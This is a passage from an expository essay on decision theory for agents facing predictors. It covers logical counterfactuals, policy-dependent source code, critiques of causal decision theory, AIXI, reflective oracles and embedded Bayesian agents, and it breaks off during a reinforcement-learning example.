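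The agent's rule requires it to consider actions it won't take, but if the agent runs on a deterministic program, it is not obvious what it is considering. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and then must choose between actions X and Y. It takes X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed up to the choice, and A returns X. The robot would like to agree with its earlier self that it could have taken Y. But if it had taken Y with the same code, A would have returned Y on the same observations for which it returns X, which is as impossible as 2 + 2 being 5.

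A "logical counterfactual" is a claim about what would have been true in an impossible situation of this kind. Functional decision theory relies on such claims because it requires the agent to consider what would happen if its decision function had a different output. Taylor doubts that anyone can give a good account of them, since reasoning about an impossible world eventually leads to a contradiction. She offers two alternatives.

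The first, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that if the robot took X, there is no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. Before it acted, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could reason from "if I take X" and "if I take Y" without contradicting anything it knew. Subjective implication decision theory works this way.

These conditionals are useful only while the robot is uncertain. Suppose X is taking the ten and Y is taking the five. Someone with a faster computer, who has already run A, knows that the robot won't take the five. For this person, every material conditional that starts "if the robot takes the five" is true, so they can't use these conditionals to tell whether the robot chose well. Taylor considers this the main problem with the view, because one agent can't easily judge another's decision when they know different things.

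She later came to prefer policy-dependent source code. On this view, the robot's mistake was to imagine a different action while keeping the same code. A given program can implement only one policy, and A's policy is to take X after reading "A". A robot that would take Y after reading "A" must therefore have some other code, perhaps B. But then it would have read "B" instead of "A". So the situation the robot tried to imagine, in which it reads "A" and takes Y, could never have happened.

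This breaks the usual assumption that what an agent observes depends only on what it has already done. If the robot reads its code at nine and acts at noon, what it reads at nine depends on what it would do at noon. Taylor accepts that the difference extends further back. If the robot had code B, its programmers would have written B, so something about them would have to be different too. She expects such differences to end somewhere, for instance in different initial conditions, random events or laws of physics.

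This view resolves the conflict in Taylor's account of the agent that runs on C. For one of its options, that agent couldn't assume both that C would match its action and that C's program was fixed. It can now drop the second assumption. The view also keeps spurious proofs from misleading a robot. Such a proof shows that A won't output Y, but a robot that supposes it takes Y also supposes that its code isn't A, so it can't infer from the proof what would happen if it took Y. Taylor concludes that the robot doesn't need the chicken rule. She also compares reading "my code is A" to learning that a predictor expects the robot to act as A does. In both cases, a robot comparing policies has to imagine that it would have learned something else.

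The view doesn't specify which other code the robot would have had. One commenter suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way of applying her idea, but agreed that the alternative code is underdetermined and that the theory is not yet worked out.

### Demski's objection

Demski objects that a world where the agent's code is different may also differ in other ways, and that the agent may prefer that world for irrelevant reasons. He imagines an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left path, which gives a reward of 10, and a right path, which gives 5. It has had plenty of time to learn that left is better. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. The most plausible world containing such code may be one where this choice hardly ever comes up and going right gives a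 completely different reward.

Suppose the agent thinks that in 90% of the worlds where its code goes right, the right path yields 5, and in the other 10% it yields 100. Going right then has an expected value of 14.5, but the agent goes right and gets 5.

Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals are at least as strange. They require the agent to imagine that a program known to choose the best option returns "right" when left is obviously best. She thinks an agent that resolves to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to discover that it isn't purely an optimizer.

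Demski then gave a more specific version of his worry, in which some of the programs the agent might have contain a built-in exception. The Nth of these goes right if it has made at least N choices and has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose about one in ten of the worlds containing such programs is far better than the real one. The agent can then expect to find a program in one of these better worlds by around N = 10. Once the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, that program would go right. The agent goes right too, because going left would lead it to conclude that it lives in a worse world. It therefore never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason.

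Taylor replied that if the agent supposed that it went right, it could conclude that going right achieves its goal best, that it has a different goal, or that it isn't an optimizer. Logical counterfactuals require the first conclusion, which she considered the least believable. She granted that the other two might be strange in a problematic way and that her view would have much in common with evidential decision theory. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail.

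Taylor may well be right about which world is most believable, but this doesn't answer the objection. An agent that supposes the same program goes right in the same world correctly concludes that it would get 5, even though this supposition is less believable. Demski's agent makes the same mistake as the homeowner who pays the blackmailer. Both prefer an action because it is more common in fortunate worlds, although taking it doesn't make the actual world more fortunate.

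### Holding the prediction fixed

Causal decision theory avoids this mistake by holding the prediction fixed when comparing actions. The causal agent therefore takes both boxes, defects against its twin and refuses the blackmailer. Even if it is certain that the prediction will match its action, it evaluates the option it won't take by supposing that the predictor was wrong.

That supposition seems harmless when the predictor is a person. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed replaces the person with the laws of nature. Suzie believes that the distant past and the laws together determine everything she does, but that she is still free to choose. Billy offers her two bets on P, the proposition that the world's condition on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now lower her hand. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering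 it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2: lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better in both columns, and Suzie can't affect what happened 10 million years before Christ, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if she raises her hand, the past and the laws did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. Causal decision theory therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

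One response is to exclude the $10 win and the $10 loss, since determinism rules them out. That leaves a loss of $1 from Bet 1 and a gain of $1 from Bet 2, so Suzie should take Bet 2. Taylor's rule excludes outcomes in this way. Ahmed answers that causal theorists can't do the same without giving up their theory, which requires Suzie to evaluate both bets using the probability she gives P before she decides.

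Denying determinism doesn't help either. Suppose the laws make it only 80% likely that some feature of the past, Q, is present if she lowers her hand, and 20% likely if she raises it. Raising her hand pays $3 with Q and costs $1 without it, while lowering it pays $1 with Q and costs $3 without it. Raising is again better whether or not Q is present, but it loses 20 cents on average, while lowering gains 20 cents.

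Suzie's choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so a committed two-boxer might accept the result. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. He also thinks the case is harder to dismiss than one with a supernatural predictor, because many sensible people believe in determinism.

Wolfgang Schwarz is less convinced, and suggests in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that the way Ahmed describes the bets influences people's answers. If Billy settles them by watching Suzie's hand, the payoff depends on what she does and not on the ancient past, so she should lower her hand according to causal decision theory too. If the payoff really depends on the ancient past, Schwarz considers this an ordinary Newcomb problem and leans towards saying she should raise it. He thinks a bet on the laws themselves is the real challenge.

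### Betting on the laws

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past. Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws that the agent thinks is probably true. Let H state that the world's condition at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent will raise its hand. The agent faces two separate problems:

- **The laws.** Raising its hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. The agent cares only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods.
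- **The past.** The agent gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if it keeps its hand down.

It seems obvious that the agent should endorse D in the problem about the laws. In the problem about the past, H corresponds to a forecast of one-boxing, so a two-boxer should keep its hand down and take the small prize. Elga proves that no theory in a very large family can recommend both choices. These theories value an option by its expected payoff on the supposition that the agent takes it. They include evidential decision theory and most versions of causal decision theory, which differ only in how the agent makes the supposition.

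If D is true, H is true exactly when the agent raises its hand. On each supposition, one of the four combinations of H and D is therefore impossible, and the other three have probabilities that add up to 1:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing it raises its hand | a | b | impossible | c |
| Supposing it keeps its hand down | impossible | d | e | f |

The proof then takes a few lines:

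1. Endorsing D pays off with probability a, and denying it pays off with probability d + f. To endorse D, the agent needs a to be greater than d + f, so a must be greater than d.
2. In the problem about the past, the large prize has probability a + b if the agent raises its hand and d if it doesn't. A two-boxer keeps its hand down however large M is compared with T. This requires a + b to be no greater than d, so a can't be greater than d.
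3. The two requirements contradict each other.

Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* that a causal theorist wants to hold the past and the laws fixed while comparing actions, because the agent can't influence either. But in a deterministic world the past and the laws together settle what the agent does, so the theorist can't hold both fixed and still vary the action.

Elga surveys several solutions, and each has a drawback. The agent could follow Cian Dorr in holding only the laws fixed and letting the past vary with its action. It would then endorse D, but it would also raise its hand for the large prize, as a one-boxer would. James Joyce argues that betting on the past is not a genuine Newcomb problem, and Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what the agent should do in either case. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, suggest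 adding impossible worlds to the usual account of what would have happened, but this brings back the kind of supposition that Taylor wanted to avoid. Elga, who is a causal theorist, wishes he didn't have to choose between these options, and he leaves the choice open.

### Fusco's reply

Fusco tries to keep both verdicts. Elga's proof uses the same probabilities for both problems, but Fusco argues that the agent's probabilities can change once it learns which prizes are on offer. New prizes can make the agent more likely to take an action, and if it trusts the predictor, it then becomes more confident that the predictor predicted that action.

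In her example, someone who lives in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that he would go. He begins 75% confident that he will stay, and so 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken. If he is a causal agent, he then values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. As he leans towards staying, he becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

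Now suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she forecast that he would stay, and that he gets another $5 if he goes to Secaucus. Going is always worth $5 more, so he goes, and on the way he becomes confident that she didn't pay him the $20. He starts with the same beliefs in both cases but has different ones by the time he acts. Fusco thinks the agent in Elga's problems can likewise become confident that it will raise its hand when it bets on the laws, and that it won't when it bets on the past. If it faces both bets at once, adding their payoffs gives a new problem in which keeping its hand down may no longer dominate.

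This shows that Elga's two problems need not share one set of probabilities, but changing the probabilities isn't enough to make a causal agent endorse D. Suppose the agent has become nearly certain that it will raise its hand, that H is true and that D is true. If it holds H fixed when it considers keeping its hand down, it will conclude that D's prediction would be false, so D would be false and denying D would pay off. In the terms of Elga's proof, holding H fixed makes a + b equal to d, so a can't exceed d whatever probabilities the agent starts from.

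The Hoboken case is different because the predictor can make a mistake and still be the same predictor, and nobody wins money by proving her wrong. An agent that proved D wrong would win its bet against D. Fusco's agent can therefore endorse D only if, in that problem, it holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. Fusco says her approach doesn't have to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different, but its verdict on the first bet seems to depend on the answer.

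### Where the positions differ

On all of these positions, an agent may be certain that a hidden prediction will match its action. They differ over what the agent should assume about the prediction when it considers doing something else.

| Position | The prediction, if the agent considers another action | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Bet on the laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's rule | matches that action too | takes one box | pays | endorses D |
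| Evidential decision theory | probably matches that action too | takes one box | pays | endorses D |
| Policy-dependent source code, comparing whole policies | differs, because the agent's code would have differed | takes one box | refuses | endorses D if the laws stay fixed |
| Causal decision theory, with the past held fixed | stays the same and turns out wrong | takes both boxes | refuses | denies D |
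| Fusco's version | stays the same, though the agent's confidence in it changes as it decides | takes both boxes | refuses | endorses D, on her account |

The entries for Taylor's rule assume that the agent is certain of the prediction and, in the last column, also certain of D. If the agent is less certain, applying the rule requires the probabilities that evidential decision theory supplies.

An agent gets the highest average payoff by taking one box and refusing the blackmailer. Policy-dependent source code is the only position in the table that recommends both, because it has the agent compare whole policies before seeing a letter. But to evaluate a policy, the agent must know how the prediction would have depended on it. The termite case specifies this by stating when the predictor sends a letter. Demski's left-right example doesn't specify it, so the agent assumes whatever world seems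 most plausible and goes the wrong way.

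## Can a world model contain both the agent and its predictor?

Demski's agent judges which worlds are plausible using its world model, which we can treat as a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. If a predictor has modelled the agent, the true world contains a model of the agent, so at least one hypothesis on the list must contain one too. The ideal agent described by the best-known theory has no such hypothesis on its list.

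### Why AIXI leaves itself out

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical description of an agent that does as well as possible in a world it doesn't yet know. In each round it takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that read its actions and produce percepts. It works in three steps:

1. Give each program a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. A 10-bit hypothesis gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
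2. After each percept, multiply every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that percept, and rescale the weights.
3. Take the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward, looking ahead without limit.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI the first complete theory of AI and a gold standard for practical programs.

The list covers every world that a program can simulate, but no program can compute AIXI. A program that runs forever can approximate the weighted predictions from below, but it can't compute how close its approximation is. No program can approximate AIXI's choice of action even in this way. A world that contains a second AIXI, or a predictor that works out exactly what AIXI will do, is therefore not on the list, so AIXI gives it zero probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser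 and colleagues, 2025) calls agents of this kind "decoupled" because they treat their own policy as separate from the world they are learning about.

The omission does less harm in Newcomb's problem than we might expect. AIXI sees inside the opaque box only after choosing, so a short program could read the choice and then produce a full box for one-boxers and an empty one for two-boxers. An agent facing a perfect hidden predictor would see the same thing. Over many rounds, AIXI could come to believe this hypothesis and take one box. It would predict the money correctly but misunderstand why the box was full, since the box is actually filled before the choice.

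This substitute fails if the forecast affects something the agent sees before it acts. Suppose the neighbour offers the agent a lift whenever he has written "no umbrella". A program that simulates this world has to produce the offer before it reads the action. Unless AIXI's behaviour follows some simpler pattern, the program would have to predict AIXI, which no program can do.

### The grain of truth

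An agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives the true world a probability above zero. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this condition in 1993 to study players who learn about each other. The condition matters because it ensures that, with probability 1, the agent's predictions about everything still to come converge to the true probabilities. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The world need not be repetitive or stable, and it may contain other learning agents.

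The prior weight the agent gave the true world also limits its prediction error. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the expected error, added up over the agent's whole life and measured in bits, can't exceed −log₂ of that weight. If the weight was 1/1,024, the expected total is at most 10 bits, however long the agent lives.

The condition is hard to meet when the world contains another learner. Suppose Ann and Bob play a repeated game. Each lists policies the other might follow, gives each policy some probability, and plays the best reply to the resulting predictions.

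1. Ann's best reply to her list may be a policy that is missing from Bob's list. Bob then has no grain of truth.
2. Bob adds it. This changes his predictions, and so may change his own best reply.
3. His new best reply may be missing from Ann's list. If she adds it, her best reply may change, and the policy that Bob added is out of date.

Ann and Bob need lists that already contain the best replies to those same lists. A diagonal argument shows that even a list of every program isn't long enough. Suppose a program P could predict any program's output. Then we could write a program D that, like the contrary box, runs P on D's own code and outputs the opposite of P's prediction, so P would be wrong about D. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that simulation also fails when there are cycles, because if A has to simulate B and B has to simulate A, neither can finish.

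### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The usual example determines whether a given program will ever stop, but it works only for programs that don't use an oracle. To determine whether programs that use this oracle will stop, we need a second, stronger oracle, then a third for programs that use the second, and so on without end.

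Benja Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this hierarchy with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that consult the very same oracle. Each question has the form "does machine M, given this input, output 1 with probability greater than p?" If M always produces an answer, and q is its true probability of outputting 1, the oracle follows three rules:

- If p is below q, it answers "yes".
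- If p is above q, it answers "no".
- If p equals q exactly, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A machine can use these answers to find q to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. It tests 1/2 first, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers locate q within 1/1,024.

The third rule is what makes self-reference harmless. Consider a machine that knows its own code, asks the oracle "do I output 1 with probability greater than one half?", and then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Its chance of outputting 1 is the chance that the oracle says "no":

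| Chance that the oracle says "yes" | Chance that the machine outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | "no" |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either, at random |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | "yes" |
| 0 | 1 | "yes" |

Only the middle row is consistent. The oracle has to answer by tossing a fair coin, so the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 70% of the time. With the original threshold, the machine would still output 1 half the time if it queried the oracle 101 times and output the opposite of the majority answer, because the majority of 101 fair coin tosses is equally likely to be heads or tails.

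The sharp contrarian in an earlier example made every announced probability false because its behaviour jumped as the announcement passed 0.5. This machine's behaviour also jumps, but it receives only a "yes" or "no" from the oracle, not the exact probability. At the threshold, the oracle chooses its answer by coin toss, so the probability of the machine's action can take the values that the jump would otherwise skip.

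A predictor and an agent can consult the same oracle. Suppose the neighbour asks whether the agent will take the umbrella with probability above one half, and writes down the answer. The agent asks whether the neighbour will write "umbrella" with probability above one half, and does the opposite. If the neighbour were more likely to write "umbrella", the agent would leave it behind, so the oracle would answer "no" and the neighbour wouldn't write "umbrella" after all. The same reasoning rules out the reverse. The only consistent solution is for both to act at random with even odds, so the neighbour's prediction is right half the time. The oracle gives each of them correct beliefs about the other, but it doesn't let the neighbour reliably predict an agent that is trying to avoid being predicted.

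*Reflective Oracles* proves that an oracle of this kind exists. Leike and colleagues (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used it to fix AIXI's list of hypotheses. They replaced the hypotheses with all machines that have access to a reflective oracle, and proved that the best policy for an agent with these hypotheses is itself such a machine. The list therefore includes worlds containing other agents as powerful as the one using the list, so Ann and Bob can each have a grain of truth.

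### Self-AIXI

Leike's agents can predict each other, but they don't predict themselves. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that has a second list of hypotheses, about its own policy. For each action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and afterwards behaving as its self-model predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, without planning its whole future. As the agent learns from its past choices, it comes to expect that it will keep choosing this way, so looking one step ahead gradually has the effect of looking further.

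Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the agent's mixture of possible policies dominates its actual policy, which amounts to the agent having a grain of truth about itself. They didn't prove that any suitable list of policies satisfies this assumption. Cole Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to supply such a list in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Meulemans and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time.

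Another of the assumptions turned out to be false for the most natural prior. Roughly, it requires that the agent's self-model not predict much worse performance after an unusual action than after a usual one. Suppose an action helps only if the agent follows it with a second, unfamiliar action. If the self-model predicts that the agent would bungle the second action, an agent that looks one step ahead never takes the first, so it never finds out that it would have managed the second. The chess player who wouldn't endanger her queen because she expected to bungle the checkmate reasoned the same way.

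Meulemans and colleagues prove that this sort of failure can happen to Self-AIXI, and to any agent that looks ahead a fixed number of steps, when its prior favours short programs. For some computable environment and some programming language used to measure program length, the agent never converges to the best policy, even though it has a grain of truth. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability. The agent then becomes approximately optimal in the long run, and the proof doesn't need the disputed assumptions.

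Self-AIXI has separate models of itself and the world. It updates its beliefs about its policy only from its actions, and its beliefs about its environment only from its percepts. If the neighbour's slip depends on the agent's policy, Self-AIXI cannot represent that connection. A related agent, joint AIXI, uses a single list of hypotheses about actions and percepts together. But Wyeth and Hutter, who proposed it in 2025, pointed out that if the list contains only ordinary programs, the agent's own behaviour is missing from it again.

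### Hypotheses about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues combine the single list with an oracle. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, gives a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent's policy and surroundings together. In each round, the agent updates its beliefs when it takes an action and again when it receives a percept.

Newcomb's problem shows what the first update does. Suppose the agent considers four universes:

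| Universe | Prior | After the agent takes one box | After the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box, box is full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent takes one box, box is empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agent takes both, box is full | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Agent takes both, box is empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |

The choice doesn't affect the box in any of these universes. But taking one box eliminates the last two universes and makes it 90% likely that the box is full. The agent expects $900,000 from one box and $101,000 from both, the same values as for a 90% accurate predictor. An agent that kept its beliefs about its choice separate from its beliefs about the box would also start with a 50% chance of one-boxing and a 50% chance of a full box. But it would learn nothing about the box from its choice, so it would expect $1,000 more from taking both.

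The agent evaluates each action by conditioning on it, so it follows evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues consider the causal alternative, in which the agent updates only on percepts. They reject it because it rules out cooperation between similar agents and fits badly with current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. The second reason is one of convenience. They also argue that treating an action as an intervention from outside makes sense only if the agent is outside the system it models.

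They also claim to achieve the goal of functional decision theory without its logical counterfactuals. The agent is unsure which program it is running and treats an action as evidence about that, so it never has to suppose that its program returns something it doesn't return. In their words, such agents "act as if their actions decide which universe they live in". This is close to Taylor's policy-dependent source code, in which a robot that imagines a different action also imagines different code. But Taylor's robot can compare whole policies before it observes anything, whereas this agent conditions on one action at a time, so it pays the blackmailer as any evidential agent does.

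The agent also has act credences, because its list of universes implies a probability for each of its own next actions. When ranking its options, an agent with a short planning horizon uses these probabilities to predict what it will do after its plan runs out. An agent that plans without limit only needs them to be above zero, so that it can condition on every action.

### Where the connection comes from

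In the table, the link between the choice and the box came from a prior that I could have set differently, so we need a reason to expect such links. Meulemans and colleagues derive one from a preference for short descriptions. A universe with two copies of one agent takes about half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different agents of the same complexity, because the description needs to include the shared program only once. The prior of 2^(−K) therefore gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. They prove that under this prior an agent's policy is never independent of its environment, whatever programming language we use to measure length, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment.

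The proof uses pairs constructed to share a component, so it doesn't show how strong the link is in a typical case. It also doesn't show that the link always improves prediction. A prior that favours similar agents slows learning in universes where agents differ, and in some examples linked and unlinked priors lead to identical predictions.

An example shows how two agents can discover that they are alike. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent assigns probability α to the hypothesis that the other follows the same policy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once the agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be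 a copy.

Suppose α is 10%, and that in the early rounds half the remaining policies in the pool stop defecting after each round of mutual defection:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | defects |
| 1 | 18% | defects |
| 2 | 31% | defects |
| 3 | 47% | defects |
| 4 | 64% | cooperates |

From the fifth round on, both agents cooperate permanently. They infer that they are copies from having acted alike four times in a row, without being told. The result depends heavily on the prior. If 20% of the policies in the pool would defect forever, an agent that starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy can never become more than 36% confident of it, and both agents defect forever.

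A decoupled agent can also learn to cooperate here if its list of possible environments includes one that copies its actions. It would then believe that its cooperation causes the other agent's, much as AIXI could believe that its choice causes the box to be filled.

### What the theorems guarantee

The central result concerns what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Agents are in this equilibrium if each agent's policy is the best reply to its beliefs when it conditions those beliefs on its own actions, and the beliefs match what happens. In the approximate version, the beliefs only need to be close to correct.

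All the results in this table assume that every agent has a grain of truth, which now means that the agent gives some weight to the true universe, with itself in it. They also assume a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent gives every possible sequence of actions and percepts a probability above zero.

| Setting | Further assumptions | What the agents' behaviour approaches |
|---|---|---|
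| Repeated game in which everyone sees all actions and knows their own rewards | agents plan without limit | a subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same | agents plan without limit and share the same predictions | an embedded equilibrium, in which they also agree about what untaken actions would reveal |
| Any environment, including private observations and unknown rewards | agents plan without limit | a version in which the agents' private histories may be correlated |
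| The same | agents look a fixed number of steps ahead; several conditions, including the one that fails for Self-AIXI | roughly the same version |
| The same | agents look further and further ahead, with shrinking errors | roughly the same version |

"Approaches" means that for any margin of error, however small, there is a time after which the agents are very likely to be within it. The theorems don't give a useful estimate of how long that takes.

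To show that agents can meet the first assumption, Meulemans and colleagues construct suitable lists of universes in two ways. One uses the reflective oracle. If we put any number of these agents into an environment that a machine with the oracle can run, the resulting universe is on the agents' own list. The other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agents' own predictions, such as whether the probability that the next bit is 1 is greater than p.

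Both devices have drawbacks. Some machines can run forever without answering, and the reflective oracle may divide the missing probability between the possible outputs in any proportion. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat its chance of outputting 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The new device excludes such machines, but it requires all agents to have the same prior and limits how many questions they may ask before each action, so they can only approximate the best plan.

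The reflective-oracle result means a world model can contain both the agent and its predictor. The agent's program is a machine with the oracle, so a predictor with the same oracle can use it to determine what that program will do and fill the box based on the answer. If the agent doesn't act at random, the predictor can be right every time. This universe is on the agent's list, and the agent's predictions about what it will see converge to the truth.

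The oracle doesn't help a predictor who has to hand the slip to an agent that defies it. The world model still contains both of them, and the agent can learn that the slip is always wrong.

### What the agent believes about actions it doesn't take

Convergence covers only what the agent actually sees. Suppose it has become almost certain that it will take one box and find it full. To choose sensibly it also needs a belief about taking both, and its experience is compatible with several:

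| In the rare universes where it takes both boxes | What it expects from taking both | Does it keep taking one box? |
|---|---|---|
| the opaque box is empty | $1,000 | yes |
| both boxes are empty | nothing | yes |
| the opaque box is full | $1,001,000 | no |

As the probability of these rare universes shrinks to zero, all three sets of beliefs converge to the same certainty about what will happen. Meulemans and colleagues define the agent's belief about an action it doesn't take as the limit of its conditional probabilities along such a sequence of beliefs. This limit gives a value where the ratio formula would give 0/0, but the value depends on the sequence.

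Equilibrium rules out the last row, because that agent would take both boxes and its belief that it takes one would be false. It allows the second row, where the agent is wrong about an action it never tries. An agent in equilibrium can therefore be too pessimistic about actions it doesn't take, but not too optimistic.

Pessimistic mistakes can support almost any behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every environment and every set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent is in equilibrium if it takes the $5 bill every day and is sure that taking the $10 bill would earn it nothing. This is the five-and-ten problem again, but it arises without any proofs or Löb's theorem. In a repeated game with known rewards, the agent can be wrong only about how others would respond. If it also has to learn its rewards,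 nothing prevents it from being wrong about the $10 bill.

The problem may be worse for an agent that treats its actions as evidence. A decoupled agent has to believe that the $10 bill is worthless to leave it, but an embedded agent can leave a bill it accepts is good because it believes that only agents in miserable universes take it. This is a form of Demski's objection to Taylor.

The embedded equilibrium in the table of theorems settles these beliefs by assumption. It starts from a list of allowed universes, with probabilities, that all the agents know. Someone has to supply the right list, which might come from the agents' genetic kinship or from the way a designer trained them. The list then determines what an action that the agent never takes would reveal. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the two players always act alike under the list, but not if they act independently.

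An agent could instead try the action. A broad prior gives it some incentive to try, since what it learns may be worth more than the reward it gives up, but a strong enough belief that the action would be disastrous outweighs that incentive. Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true, guarantees that a decoupled agent eventually does as well as possible. Meulemans and colleagues warn that the agent may achieve this by disabling itself, because every policy is equally good once it can no longer affect anything. They leave open whether the method can be adapted to agents that model themselves as part of the world.

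### Foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues relate their agent to foundation models, the large neural networks behind current AI systems. Such a network learns to predict the next item in a sequence. In an agent's records, that item may be something the agent saw or did, so the network predicts percepts and actions jointly, like the mixture of universes. It also predicts other predictors without simulating them simulating it, so it avoids the loop that A and B got stuck in. Any explicit reasoning it does about what others expect can go only to a limited depth. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain nothing from that reasoning, because it adds computation but no new observations.

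The paper suggests that many deployed agents will share the same underlying model, and that recognising this could help them coordinate with little communication. The theory makes this plausible for agents that condition on their own actions, but the paper argues for it from the structure of these systems and doesn't test it. The convergence theorems cover only the planners in the table, not a network that chooses its actions in some other way, such as by writing out a chain of reasoning.

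Training is the largest difference. The ideal agent starts with a prior over all the universes on its list and updates it exactly on one unbroken history, while a network adjusts its parameters in small steps on batches of separate episodes. Meulemans and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether such training can approximate Bayesian prediction, from a prior that favours simple worlds, well enough to anticipate a changing future. Developers also commonly use the trained predictor only as a starting point for a policy, which they then improve by rewarding what worked in the past, so the finished agent may not plan with its predictions.

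### What a computable agent has to give up

Nobody can build a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer that eventually converges to the right one. But the program can't determine when its guesses are good enough. An agent that has to act must use the guesses it has so far, and a predictor that stopped its calculation at a different point may have different ones. Their beliefs about each other may then be inconsistent, which is the problem the oracle was introduced to solve.

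No program can remove this limitation. Suppose a program always answered the oracle's questions in finite time, tossing coins where necessary. A machine could then run through every possible result of the coin tosses, calculate exactly how likely the program is to say "yes", and always do the opposite of the likelier answer. The program would be wrong about that machine. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because a machine can only collect its answers and can't compute their exact probabilities.

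The agent and the predictor must also consult the same oracle, because more than one may exist and they can disagree. For example, if two machines each query an oracle for the other's likely output and then copy the answer, both could output 1 under one oracle and 0 under another. Both oracles give consistent beliefs, but a predictor using the first would be wrong about an agent using the second. The existence proofs show that agents can predict one another if they already share an oracle, but not how separately built agents would come to share one.

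## What can an agent believe about a predictor too complex to model?

An agent without a reflective oracle may be unable to model a predictor that has far more computing power than the agent, or whose methods the agent can't work out. The agent can still learn from experience which actions lead to the best results, without modelling the predictor. Or it can adopt a belief about only part of the predictor's behaviour, such as "the slip is right at least nine times in ten", without assuming anything about the rest.

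### Learning from rewards alone

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The theory usually assumes that the environment responds only to those actions, but a policy-dependent environment also responds to the policy behind them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. The car has fewer accidents on careful days and loses little time, so careful driving looks better. But once many careful cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, other drivers start cutting in front of them. As with the would-be security guard that stole only at random, the experiment measured the effect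 of driving carefully on some days, not the effect of a policy of careful driving.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study a related kind of environment, which can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments.

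Bell and colleagues study "value-based" learners, which keep an estimate of the reward each action brings and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The average rewards are:

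- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 10p + 5
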